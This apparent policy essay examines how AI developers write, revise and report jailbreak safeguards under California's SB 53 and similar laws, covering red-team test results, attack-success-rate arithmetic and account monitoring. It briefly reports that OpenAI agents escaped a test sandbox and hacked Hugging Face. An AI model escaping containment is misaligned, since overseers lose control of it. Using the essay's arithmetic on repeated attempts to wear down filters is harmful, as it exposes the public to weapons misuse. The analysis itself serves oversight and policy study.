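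Anthropic has been more specific about what its safeguards cover. When it re-released Claude Fable 5, it listed the cyber harms it had built the model's classifiers to block and those it had not. It also published an early draft of a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. With an agreed scale, a company could promise to withhold a model while any jailbreak that testers had found above a stated severity remained unfixed.

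Meta has also published a policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies and finds provisions on accountability and policy updates in all twelve, including Meta's. These provisions help establish who answers for a decision, but they don't determine how well a model must resist attack before Meta releases it.

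| Company | Operative words on safeguards | Who decides that they suffice |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Measures must "sufficiently minimize risk" | OpenAI's leadership, advised by an internal group |
| Google DeepMind | Residual risk at "an acceptable level" | Google; an "appropriate governance function" may accept the risk of low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers |
| xAI | Risks "acceptable"; "robustly resisting" attacks is an objective | xAI |
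| Anthropic | "Additional safeguards" at capability thresholds | Anthropic |

These documents go further than the laws in one respect. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk apparently leaves out cyberattacks that a person directs, but OpenAI, Google and xAI all address models that help human attackers. OpenAI and xAI wrote their documents partly with a European Union code of practice in mind, which may explain some of the extra coverage. Whether California could enforce the passages on human attackers is uncertain. A company could argue that they fall outside the law's definition of a framework, which covers only protocols for catastrophic risk. The state could answer that the company published them as part of its framework and must follow the whole document.

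The wording of a commitment is also a poor guide to how strong the safeguards are. In FAR.AI's July 2026 tests of four models, the two that held up best came from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose commitments are general. xAI's framework had a numeric limit until the end of June, but its Grok 4.5 was far cheaper to jailbreak. Four models are too few to show a pattern, but they show that a company can build strong safeguards without promising them, and that a number in a framework may not measure resistance to jailbreaks at all.

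### xAI's ceiling of one answer in twenty

The limit first appeared in xAI's August 2025 Risk Management Framework, which made deployment conditional on "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" (xAI, 2025). The queries came from an internal biology and chemistry benchmark that xAI developed with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. This was a rare example of a developer setting itself a performance target for a misuse safeguard.

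xAI (2025) repeated the condition in the framework that it wrote for SB 53, dated 30 December 2025. The law took effect two days later. Assuming that xAI was a large frontier developer, as its document implies, the California attorney general could then have sought a penalty if the company had released a model that exceeded the limit. For about six months, the state could enforce a numeric safeguard standard against one company, at a level the company had chosen for itself.

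The framework of 30 June 2026 does not include the limit. It also leaves out the earlier documents' list of the steps towards a biological or chemical weapon at which xAI's filters would block help.

The ceiling had serious weaknesses as a measure of jailbreak resistance. xAI did not specify whether the restricted queries included jailbreaks or only plain questions. A model might refuse 99% of plain questions and still answer the same questions under a simple disguise. xAI also did not state how many attempts the model had to withstand. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, a user would have about even odds of getting an answer within 14 attempts.

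Real attempts are not independent, which could make the ceiling weaker or stronger than those odds suggest. If a model always answered the same 5% of questions, anyone who asked one of them would get help on the first try, but repeating any other question would never work. An average over the whole set doesn't show this difference, and it counts a dangerous question the same as a fairly harmless one.

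A numerical limit can also be lenient. The same framework allowed xAI to deploy a model with a dishonesty rate just under 1 in 2 on MASK, a test of whether a model lies under pressure. Such limits are attractive because an official with the test results can compare them with the limit without having to decide what "acceptable" means.

xAI still has results that it could turn into a commitment. xAI has publicised a finding by the testing company LatchBio that a later model, Grok 4.6, refused dangerous biology queries more reliably than any other frontier system in the test. LatchBio's score combines the refusal rate on dangerous queries with the rate at which a model helps with routine ones, so a model can't do well by refusing everything. But a good score for one model is a fact about the past. It does not oblige xAI to hold back the next model if it scores worse.

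### One commitment written two ways

Suppose Northgate is choosing between two sentences for its framework. The vague version is:

> Northgate maintains robust safeguards against jailbreaks and releases a model only when the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable.

The precise version is:

> Before releasing any model that reaches our biological threshold, we will pay an independent team to attack the release version for forty hours. We will not release the model if the team finds one jailbreak that gets forbidden answers to at least eight of ten test requests.

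The table sets out what an investigator would need in order to prove a breach of each.

| What happened | Evidence under the vague version | Evidence under the precise version |
|---|---|---|
| Northgate hired no outside team | Proof that it made no judgement about the risk at all | The release date and the absence of a test report |
| The team attacked an earlier version of the model | Proof that managers knew the test told them too little to judge the risk | Records that show which version the team attacked |
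| The team found a jailbreak that worked on nine requests, and Northgate released the model | Internal messages showing that managers thought the risk unacceptable | The test report and the release date |
| The team found nothing, and a stranger published a jailbreak a month later | Probably none, unless Northgate had ignored warnings | None, because Northgate kept its promise |

Under the vague version, an investigator has to establish what Northgate's managers believed. A manager who sincerely thought the risk acceptable has kept the promise, even if most experts would disagree. The word "robust" is a little easier for the state to enforce, because it describes the safeguards rather than anyone's opinion of them. If an expert could bypass them in ten minutes, as happened with one model that the UK AI Security Institute tested, a court might find that they were not robust in any ordinary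 sense. The word gives the court little guidance if a bypass takes somewhere between ten minutes and forty hours.

The precise version also has gaps. Northgate could hire a mediocre team or choose ten easy requests. If the team found a jailbreak that worked on seven of the ten, the company could release the model, although seven dangerous answers might be enough for an attacker. It could also release the model if a jailbreak turned up in the forty-first hour. Northgate could reduce these problems by keeping both sentences, so that the model would have to pass the test and managers would still have to judge the remaining risk. Its lawyers might object that this gives the state two ways to prove a breach.

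The sentence is also precise only if its terms are, so "independent", "release version" and "forbidden answers" all need definitions. Unclear conditions have already caused trouble, as in the dispute over OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex model.

### The incentive to draft vaguely

The laws penalise a company for breaking its own framework but not for promising too little in it. If Northgate promises that its models will answer fewer than 1% of restricted queries and then releases one that answers 1.2%, it has broken the law. A competitor whose model answers 20% has not broken it if its framework requires only "acceptable" risk and its managers accepted that figure. Each precise promise gives the state another way to win a case against Northgate, and Northgate gets no legal benefit from making it.

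The fine alone may not explain much about how companies write their safeguard commitments. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is 0.2% of the annual revenue threshold for a large developer. A company's lawyers would probably worry more about an investigation, the publication of internal messages, and a delayed launch if a model narrowly missed its target.

xAI's conduct gives mixed evidence about this incentive. If legal exposure were enough to drive out numbers, xAI would have had good reason to remove its ceiling when it wrote its SB 53 framework in December 2025. It kept the ceiling and removed it half a year later. By then it had reorganised the document around the European code's terms, and that may have been the reason. The outcome is still what critics of self-set rules would expect, since the most easily enforced safeguard promise in the document was one of those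 that disappeared.

Companies also have legitimate reasons to write in general terms. Google points out that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. A test that is demanding this year may be easy or irrelevant next year, and a company committed to it may spend effort on the wrong problem. Anthropic praised SB 53 for preserving flexibility in how developers implement safety measures. But flexibility is easier to defend for methods than for results. Northgate could let its engineers choose any combination of training, filters and monitoring and still commit to how well the combination must perform.

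Another common reason for vague commitments is that details help attackers. The statutes already address much of this problem by letting a developer redact its framework to protect public safety, its cybersecurity or its trade secrets. The developer must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic similarly publishes a redacted version of its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a separate list of safety goals, and gives the full version to its board and all full-time employees. Northgate could therefore write a precise commitment and redact the sensitive parts. The public would learn less, but the company would still have a specific commitment to meet.

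### Pressures towards precision

Reputation is one source of pressure, because outsiders read these documents closely. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the commitments in each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria, which draw on practice in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, ranks and grades companies. Anthropic came first, partly because of its "comparatively established safety framework". Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh and received a failing grade.

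Such rankings make vague promises more embarrassing, but a company can tolerate a bad grade if its models sell. They also cover much more than framework wording, so a company can offset a vague promise with better scores in other areas. A polished framework takes little effort to write. METR (2025) has released a sample framework with example language that any company may copy, though it cautions that the sample does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

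Customers could ask for stronger safeguards, but left to themselves they will probably press harder for fewer refusals. A hospital group or a bank can demand test results before it signs a contract, and xAI presumably publicised Grok 4.6's refusals partly to win customers in biology. But the people at risk from a biological attack are mostly not the customers. A laboratory that buys access to a model will notice at once if the model refuses legitimate questions, but it may never learn that a stranger jailbroke the same model for something dangerous.

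Auditors may have more influence. Illinois's yearly audits begin in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The text from the Illinois General Assembly requires the auditor to report whether the developer has substantially complied and to describe any material deviations. An auditor who must sign a conclusion about "acceptable" risk may ask the company to define the word in writing, but cannot insist, because the statute does not require a measurable commitment.

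DIGIT, the office that will administer New York's act, has rulemaking power and could use it to define what "in detail" means for safeguards. For each capability threshold, the rule might require a developer to state which test it uses, how much time and skill the attackers have, what result would stop a release, and who makes the decision. A developer with no such test or limit would have to say so in writing.

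Companies would still choose their own level of safety under such a rule. Northgate could report that it tests for two hours and that no test result would stop a release. But customers, journalists and legislators could compare that with a competitor's forty hours, which they cannot do when both companies promise "acceptable" risk. xAI could still have dropped its ceiling in June 2026, but it would have had to state in the new framework that no number had replaced it.

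DIGIT would be on weaker legal ground if it set the performance standard itself. The act gives it power to implement duties that mostly involve describing, reporting and keeping commitments, and lawmakers removed the ban on unreasonably risky releases before the act took effect. A developer could argue that requiring a certain level of jailbreak resistance would restore by regulation what the legislature deliberately removed. In California, even a rule setting a minimum level of detail would probably need a new statute.

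## Changing a published framework

A developer can change its safety framework at any time. The laws regulate how the developer announces the change but let it decide what to change.

### The rules on revision

Under SB 53, a large frontier developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. One of the ten subjects the framework must cover is how the developer updates it and what would trigger an update. New York's amended act has the same annual review and deadline, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same rule in Illinois.

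SB 53 does not define "material". Deleting a promise to withhold a model that fails a test would surely be a material change, but replacing one jailbreak test with another that the company considers equivalent might not be.

SB 53 does not stop a developer from weakening a commitment just before it would bind. Suppose Northgate has adopted its precise promise to withhold any model that fails the forty-hour test, and a model fails on 1 March. Northgate deletes the promise on 2 March and releases the model on 3 March. It must publish the new framework and a justification for the change by 1 April. The justification might be only that competitors have already released similar models, and the law does not give anyone the power to reject it as inadequate.

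The state could argue that the old promise stayed in force until the new text was online, because a company must comply with the framework it publishes. That reading is sensible but fits awkwardly with the 30-day allowance, and Northgate could avoid the dispute by publishing the new text on 2 March. The justification must also be honest, because the act forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. If Northgate's own framework required sixty days' notice before any weakening, skipping the notice would be a breach.

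If Northgate had released the model before deleting the promise, the amendment would not excuse the breach.

SB 53 and the Illinois act do not require developers to keep old versions public or to mark what has changed. SB 53 makes companies retain unredacted texts, but they can keep these in their own files, so a reader who wants to compare versions may need a saved copy. Anthropic (2026) lists every version of its main safety policy since 2023 on its website and provides marked-up comparisons for several, though not for version 3.0, the most extensive rewrite. In New York, DIGIT could consider requiring a public archive.

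### Anthropic removes its commitment to pause

The most widely discussed retreat since SB 53 took effect was in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which is voluntary. The company uses a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, for SB 53. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it could not put those measures in place.

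Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. It instead recommends protections for the whole industry and states that the company "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) published its reasons the same day, arguing that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic had also found its capability thresholds harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

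*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, reports a further reason. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

The rewrite left Anthropic's existing misuse safeguards in place. For models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company promises classifiers "at least as robust as our initial Constitutional Classifiers", its earlier filters for dangerous requests and answers. It also promises access controls and continued searches for jailbreaks. The company may change its methods as long as the protection is at least as strong.

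The new policy loosened the commitments for more dangerous models. It now recommends, for the industry, safeguards that even well-resourced attackers would be unlikely to jailbreak reliably. Williams and Freund also note that the policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks, as well as references to cyber operations, although cyber had never been a formal category.

Anthropic then made four smaller revisions in less than five months, which Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* records in the changelog of version 3.4.

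| Version and date (2026) | Main change | Effect on misuse safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1, 2 April | States that Anthropic may still pause when it thinks this appropriate | Clarification only |
| 3.2, 29 April | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, request outside reviews of risk reports | No direct change, but more scrutiny |
| 3.3, 26 May | Revises the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons | Unclear, because the changelog gives no direction for the change |
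| 3.4, 8 July | Guarantees fully unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff, and requires Anthropic to disclose when it redacts the public version | No direct change |

Public reaction to version 3.0 was mostly critical. Firstpost reported that Anthropic had told Business Insider the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who followed the company closely believed it had broken its commitments, and that some concluded AI companies' safety promises were worthless.

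Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but later viewed it more favourably. They valued the regular risk reports the new policy introduced, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering more transparency in return.

### Clauses that depend on competitors

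Anthropic's old promise also had an exception that many readers seem to have missed. Williams and Freund explain that the original policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The exception in the second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its own protections if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. It would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to regulate.

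Version 3.0 reversed the starting point, so Anthropic now begins with a lower set of commitments and promises to do more under certain conditions. For jailbreaks, the most relevant condition is that a competitor adopts a significantly better protection, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost. Anthropic then promises "a significant effort" to match or exceed it, but not necessarily to delay a release. This could strengthen safeguards when rivals improve theirs, but it does little otherwise.

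In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it "may adjust our requirements" if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and assess that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's.

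The clause lets OpenAI loosen its safeguards, but its conditions limit how far. If an expert could jailbreak the rival's model in ten minutes, OpenAI safeguards that held for an hour would be more protective than the rival's, even if those on OpenAI's previous model had held for seven hours. The main constraint would then be the condition about overall risk, and OpenAI itself would judge whether it had met that condition.

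Such a clause could also weaken the 30-day rule. If Northgate put one in its SB 53 framework and then used it, the company would be following the framework rather than modifying it, so it could lower its safeguards without publishing a new version or a justification. OpenAI has promised to acknowledge any adjustment publicly, which would fill that gap, but SB 53 does not require other companies to make the same promise. Google DeepMind's framework allows similar reductions without a separate clause, because the company can consider what other public models can do when it judges the remaining risk.

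### OpenAI's rewrite after July 2026

OpenAI began rewriting its older policy, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026, after its agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra might have "critical" cyber capabilities on the company's own scale. According to the Center for AI Safety, OpenAI paused internal deployments of Astra that did not meet new security standards.

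OpenAI announced the rewrite on 18 August. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company said the framework, which mostly dated from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI also made a new kind of monitoring compulsory for reinforcement learning on its most capable models. Classifiers check the model's internal activity at every token, a small unit of text, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing required. OpenAI had not been running it on the model that escaped, because the company had underestimated what that model could do.

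These measures tightened OpenAI's control over its models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* groups them under secure research environments, monitoring and alignment research. They bear only indirectly on misuse safeguards, since a user trying to jailbreak a released chatbot would mostly face other defences.

The more direct tightening came on 1 September, when OpenAI confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level and therefore required stronger safeguards. The existing framework, written before Astra existed, already committed OpenAI to those safeguards for models at that level, so protection increased without any change to the text.

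On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still described the company as "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, outlines its safeguards from training to release, including those against misuse. Neither post is an SB 53 framework, so California could not penalise OpenAI merely for departing from the practices they describe, though it could act if either post was materially misleading.

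The August announcement did not start the 30-day period either, because that period begins when OpenAI modifies the legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to web pages, found only formatting changes when OpenAI updated that framework's page on 9 September, though it might have missed a change in a linked document.

Three days after announcing the rewrite, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training. Reactions to its new caution were mixed. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Nathan Calvin of Encode AI welcomed the request but found OpenAI's account of its past support for SB 53 "a little funny". Pranav Dixit of Business Insider pointed out that OpenAI could advertise how well its unreleased models hacked and then take credit for slowing them down. A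 Google DeepMind employee saw the breakouts as a warning but doubted that other companies would show restraint, asking, "Do you think xAI would ever slow down voluntarily?"

### The argument that fixed promises age badly

Anthropic and OpenAI both defend revising their frameworks by arguing that the technology develops beyond what the rules were written for. Anthropic points out that large language models were essentially chat programs when it wrote its first policy in September 2023. The models now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks on their own.

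Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In 2024, the company admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. It had also replaced some placeholder tests with ones it considered better, although a strict reading of the policy might have required an amendment first. Under SB 53, the state could in principle seek a penalty from a company that improved its tests before amending its framework.

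Jailbreaks make the problem worse because attackers adapt to whatever test a company publishes. A commitment can also become too weak over time. Anthropic's commitment to keep its filters at least as robust as its first ones lets engineers change their methods, which answers much of the complaint about rigidity. But filters that only match the first ones may not stop new attacks, so Anthropic may have to exceed its written minimum to maintain the same level of protection.

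According to Anthropic, the old policy's requirements also led it to develop more accurate filters, which it needed to comply with its own rules on chemical and biological weapons. The laws already let a company replace an outdated test at any time if it explains why. The fact that tests can become outdated is therefore a good reason to allow amendments, but a weaker reason to avoid precise promises.

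### Whether publication makes retreat costly

A company that weakens a public promise risks criticism from customers, staff and legislators. Anthropic faced some of this criticism in February 2026 after weakening a commitment. Within six weeks, it clarified its wording about pausing in response to readers' questions. But it did not restore the commitment, and still came first in the Future of Life Institute's summer ranking of AI companies.

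According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, the institute behind that ranking also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. Each company probably attracts less blame because the other three did the same.

Anthropic's case is weak evidence about the effects of mandatory publication, since the company had published its policy and explained its changes voluntarily. A legal duty should matter more to a company that would prefer to change its framework quietly. xAI is a closer test, and the duty to publish did not stop it from removing its one-in-twenty ceiling in June 2026. Its fall in the summer ranking may have had other causes.

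On this evidence, publicity makes it uncomfortable for a company to weaken its published framework, especially if it has built its reputation on safety. But publicity has not been enough to stop a company that sees a strong commercial reason to do so.

### Whether penalties make companies promise less

The incentive to draft vaguely should also encourage companies to drop precise promises they have already made. Anthropic dropped its pause commitment, but this is weak evidence for the theory because the commitment was in a voluntary policy that SB 53's penalties apparently did not cover. The company cited competition, unclear thresholds and the difficulty of meeting the highest standards alone. Its lawyers might have feared that a court would treat the policy and the framework required by SB 53 as one document, but Anthropic did not mention this in its published explanation.

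Penalties may have more influence on where companies put their promises. OpenAI says its legal framework applies only "relevant parts" of its older policy, and Anthropic also keeps the two documents separate. Companies have ordinary reasons to do this. Anthropic's idea of catastrophic risk differs from the statute's, and one legal document can serve several jurisdictions. But a company's best-known promises may then be in a policy it can rewrite without meeting the 30-day rule.

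Penalties also give companies a reason to be open about weakening a promise. Without a law like SB 53, a company under pressure could leave a promise on its website and quietly ignore it. Ignoring a promise in the framework the law requires now risks a fine, while amending it requires only a published explanation. Williams and Freund make a related point about Anthropic, arguing that honesty about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company would not follow. A published amendment at least lets customers and legislators see that the promise has become weaker, though the attorney general has no power under SB 53 to block the change.

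## Reporting safeguard tests when a model is released

Once a developer has a framework, California's law requires it to publish a transparency report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. The required contents fall far short of showing how well the safeguards held up in testing, although some companies publish more than the law requires.

### What the developer must publish

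California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, part of SB 53, requires every frontier developer to publish a report on its website no later than the model's release. The report must include the developer's web address, a way to contact it, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. A company could take most of this information from its marketing material.

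A large frontier developer must also summarise the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to follow the framework for that model. The law requires it to disclose the evaluators' involvement but not their opinions. If Northgate hired a team that thought the safeguards were weak, it would have to disclose that the team took part, but it would have to report the team's opinion only if that opinion was among the results of Northgate's own risk assessment.

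Companies can publish the required information in a system card, the technical document that describes how they built and tested a model. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) concluded that developers whose cards already contained this information would comply. For those companies, the main change is that they must keep publishing it.

### No duty to publish an attack success rate

These provisions don't require developers to publish an attack success rate. SB 53 encourages developers to match or exceed industry best practice in their disclosures but states that they don't have to.

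The best argument for such a duty relies on the requirement to summarise assessment results. If Northgate's framework makes a jailbreak test part of its risk assessment, the company must summarise the result, and the state could argue that a summary must include the main number. But the statute does not require figures, and a sentence stating that the safeguards performed well would also summarise the result.

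Northgate would have only a weak argument for leaving the test out altogether. SB 53 lists "the potential for catastrophic risks" separately from "the effectiveness of mitigations" as subjects for a framework, and the transparency report has to cover assessments only of the first. But a company can hardly assess the risk of releasing a model without considering whether its safeguards work. Northgate might also have to report the test as one of the other steps it took to follow its framework.

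Northgate could probably comply with a summary like this:

> We assessed the model's biological capabilities under our framework and found that it reaches our threshold. An outside team attacked the safeguards. After reviewing the results, our managers judged the remaining risk acceptable.

A reader can't tell from this how long the team spent testing or whether it got past the safeguards. Northgate would have to publish the success rate only if it had committed to doing so in its own framework.

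### Confidential summaries and redactions

A large developer must also send Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of frontier models. These confidential summaries are due every three months unless the developer tells the office in writing that it will follow another reasonable schedule.

Misuse safeguards can be missing when models are used inside a company. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic's classifiers against biological weapons misuse did not run on contractors' chats from May 2025 to April 2026. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August 2026 *Risk Report*. A jailbreak test could not have revealed it, because such tests measure how well classifiers work when they are on. A company might dispute whether contractors' chats count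 as internal use.

The redaction rules for frameworks also apply to transparency reports, so a developer must explain each redaction and keep the removed information for five years. Besides the grounds already mentioned, a developer may redact to protect national security or comply with other laws.

These rules apply only when a developer redacts something. Since the law requires summaries, a developer can leave out most details without having a redaction to explain. If Northgate's internal test found a 12% attack success rate and its summary omitted the figure, readers would have no sign that anything was missing. The five-year rule might not apply to the figure either.

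### False and misleading statements

SB 53 forbids every frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also forbids large developers from making such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban applies beyond transparency reports, so it could cover a launch post or an interview.

A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. If Northgate's managers honestly believed that testers had attacked the release version but never checked, the state could still argue that their statement was unreasonable.

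Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected several figures that it had labelled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". The names matter because the two versions share a model but have different safeguards. Still, because the company corrected the error quickly and openly, it seems to be the kind of innocent mistake the exemption is for.

A selective statement is harder to judge. Suppose one team attacks Northgate's model for two hours and finds nothing, while another finds a universal jailbreak in the twelfth hour. Northgate writes that "an outside team found no universal jailbreak". The statement is true but misleading about the model, and the attorney general would have a good case if an investigation turned up the other team's results. The case would be much weaker if Northgate had written only that outside teams tested the safeguards.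 The ban therefore discourages misleading claims about test results, but a cautious company can avoid the risk by publishing no results.

### The jailbreak tests of Claude Fable 5.1

Anthropic publishes far more than the minimum. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long. Fable 5.1 is the version for the general public, and Mythos 5.1 is the same model with looser safeguards, for vetted users.

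In its chapter on cyber misuse, Anthropic names the outside testers and gives figures for their work.

| Who attacked Fable 5.1 | Reported effort | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, with an automated attacker | Up to 400 calls to the model per session; eight runs per model | "Comparably robust" to Fable 5 |
| Trajectory Labs | About 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit using Fable 5.1 alone |
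| 10a Labs | More than 6,700 automated and manual prompts | No output that an attacker could turn into a weapon |
| Gray Swan, automated attack on code tasks | 24 scenarios | No working exploit |
| Gray Swan, automated attack through chat | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful information on 2 queries, both dual-use |

An exploit is a program or input that takes advantage of a software flaw, and a dual-use query is one that could serve attack or defence.

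The Trajectory Labs result depends heavily on what counts as a break. The testers reported 11 candidates. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and judged that one was work its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had obtained pieces of help that the policy also allows. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, but only because a weaker model supplied the critical steps. Anthropic expects that less capable models could produce similar results unaided. Its reasoning is plausible, and it gives enough detail for a reader to disagree. A company that published only the final count could have reported zero breaks without mentioning the 11 candidates.

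Anthropic also writes that it has found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. It rates severity by how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's abilities, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can find it. Anthropic's example of a critical jailbreak is serious on all four counts, so a universal jailbreak that only a few experts could find might not be rated critical. Anthropic's statement is therefore narrower than a claim that nobody has broken the safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity.

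A reassuring test result may not mean that a model has no serious jailbreaks, as the earlier Fable 5 shows. Before its June launch, an external bug bounty, in which a company rewards outsiders for finding flaws, ran for more than 1,000 hours without producing a universal jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek. Within weeks, a jailbreak had prompted the US government to impose export controls on the model. The test result may still have been correct, since a jailbreak can worry a government without being universal.

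The September card also reports how often Fable 5.1 responded harmlessly to clearly harmful requests. The rate was 94.67% without a system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives a model) and 99.53% in Anthropic's own chat app. The tests used single, undisguised requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages, and Anthropic ran them without the extra filters it uses in production. Because the requests were undisguised, the tests don't measure resistance to jailbreaks, and subtracting 94.67 from 100 does not give an attack success rate. Most of the gap between Fable 5.1 and the earlier Claude Opus 5 came from questions about illegal drugs.

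Anthropic doesn't report cyber capability results for Fable 5.1 itself. It says its filters were consistently triggered during these tests, and that when this happens an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers instead. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyber tasks than Opus 4.8 does. This conclusion follows for users who don't try to get past the filters, but for users with a working jailbreak it depends on the robustness tests in the table.

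### What a checker would still want to know

The table gives no hours for 10a Labs and no number of attempts per query for Gray Swan because the card omits them. The attackers' skill is also unclear. Trajectory Labs' 74 hours are hard to compare with the six hours in which the UK AI Security Institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, because the two teams attacked different models on different tasks, and one team may get far more done in an hour than the other.

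These tests also concern hacking, but the clearest example of catastrophic risk under SB 53's definition is help with chemical or biological weapons. For biology, Anthropic writes that it released Fable 5.1 with the same safeguards as Fable 5. Readers therefore know what protection the new model has, but they would need the earlier test results to judge how strong it is.

Anthropic also does not specify, in its account of its cyber robustness tests, what result would have delayed the release. Assessments of dangerous capabilities have a similar problem. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the card for the newer Claude Fable 5.2, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not reached the next biology threshold, but asked what higher number would have done so. Without such a number, readers cannot tell how close a result came to changing the company's decision.

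Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the June card, partly because the results depended on Anthropic's internal tools or on settings unavailable to the public. The research centre found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. It also criticised Anthropic for reporting declines in safety beneath a reassuring headline. The September card is better on this point because its opening summary states that the model gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models.

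OpenAI's main published figure for GPT-6 Astra is a 91.5% refusal rate on its cyber jailbreak tests. OpenAI also calls Astra "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks, including over longer tasks, citing offline tests and attacks by internal and external testers. The 91.5% figure appears in a description of improvements to the model's own training, so it probably excludes the separate classifiers. If so, the complete system may be harder to break than the figure suggests. But the test prompts came from attacks on older models, so new attacks designed for Astra might succeed more often.

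### Why a success rate needs a number of attempts

OpenAI's figure implies an attack success rate of 8.5% on its test prompts. A real attacker can try again, so their overall chance of success can be higher than this rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The earlier figure of 63% for 100 attempts at a 1% rate comes from this formula, and the table applies it to other cases.

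| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts | Within 400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 33% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | 98% |
| 8.5% | 59% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

The last column matches the number of calls that Anthropic's automated attacker could make in a session. If attempts were independent, a safeguard that stops 99% of them would almost certainly fail at least once over that many.

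Attempts to get past a safeguard usually aren't independent of each other. Suppose that one of a hundred known techniques always works against Northgate's model and the rest never do. A test that tried each technique once would report a 1% success rate, but an attacker who worked through the whole list would be certain to succeed, and anyone she told about the working technique would succeed on the first attempt. An attacker may also learn from each refusal, which makes later attempts more likely to work.

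Account monitoring can reduce an attacker's chance of success. If Northgate closed an account after 20 attempts, a user with a 1% chance of success per attempt would have about an 18% chance of getting through before losing access. With five accounts, she would again have 100 attempts and a 63% chance. The danger therefore depends on how quickly the company notices an attacker and how easily she can return, which a test of the model alone does not measure.

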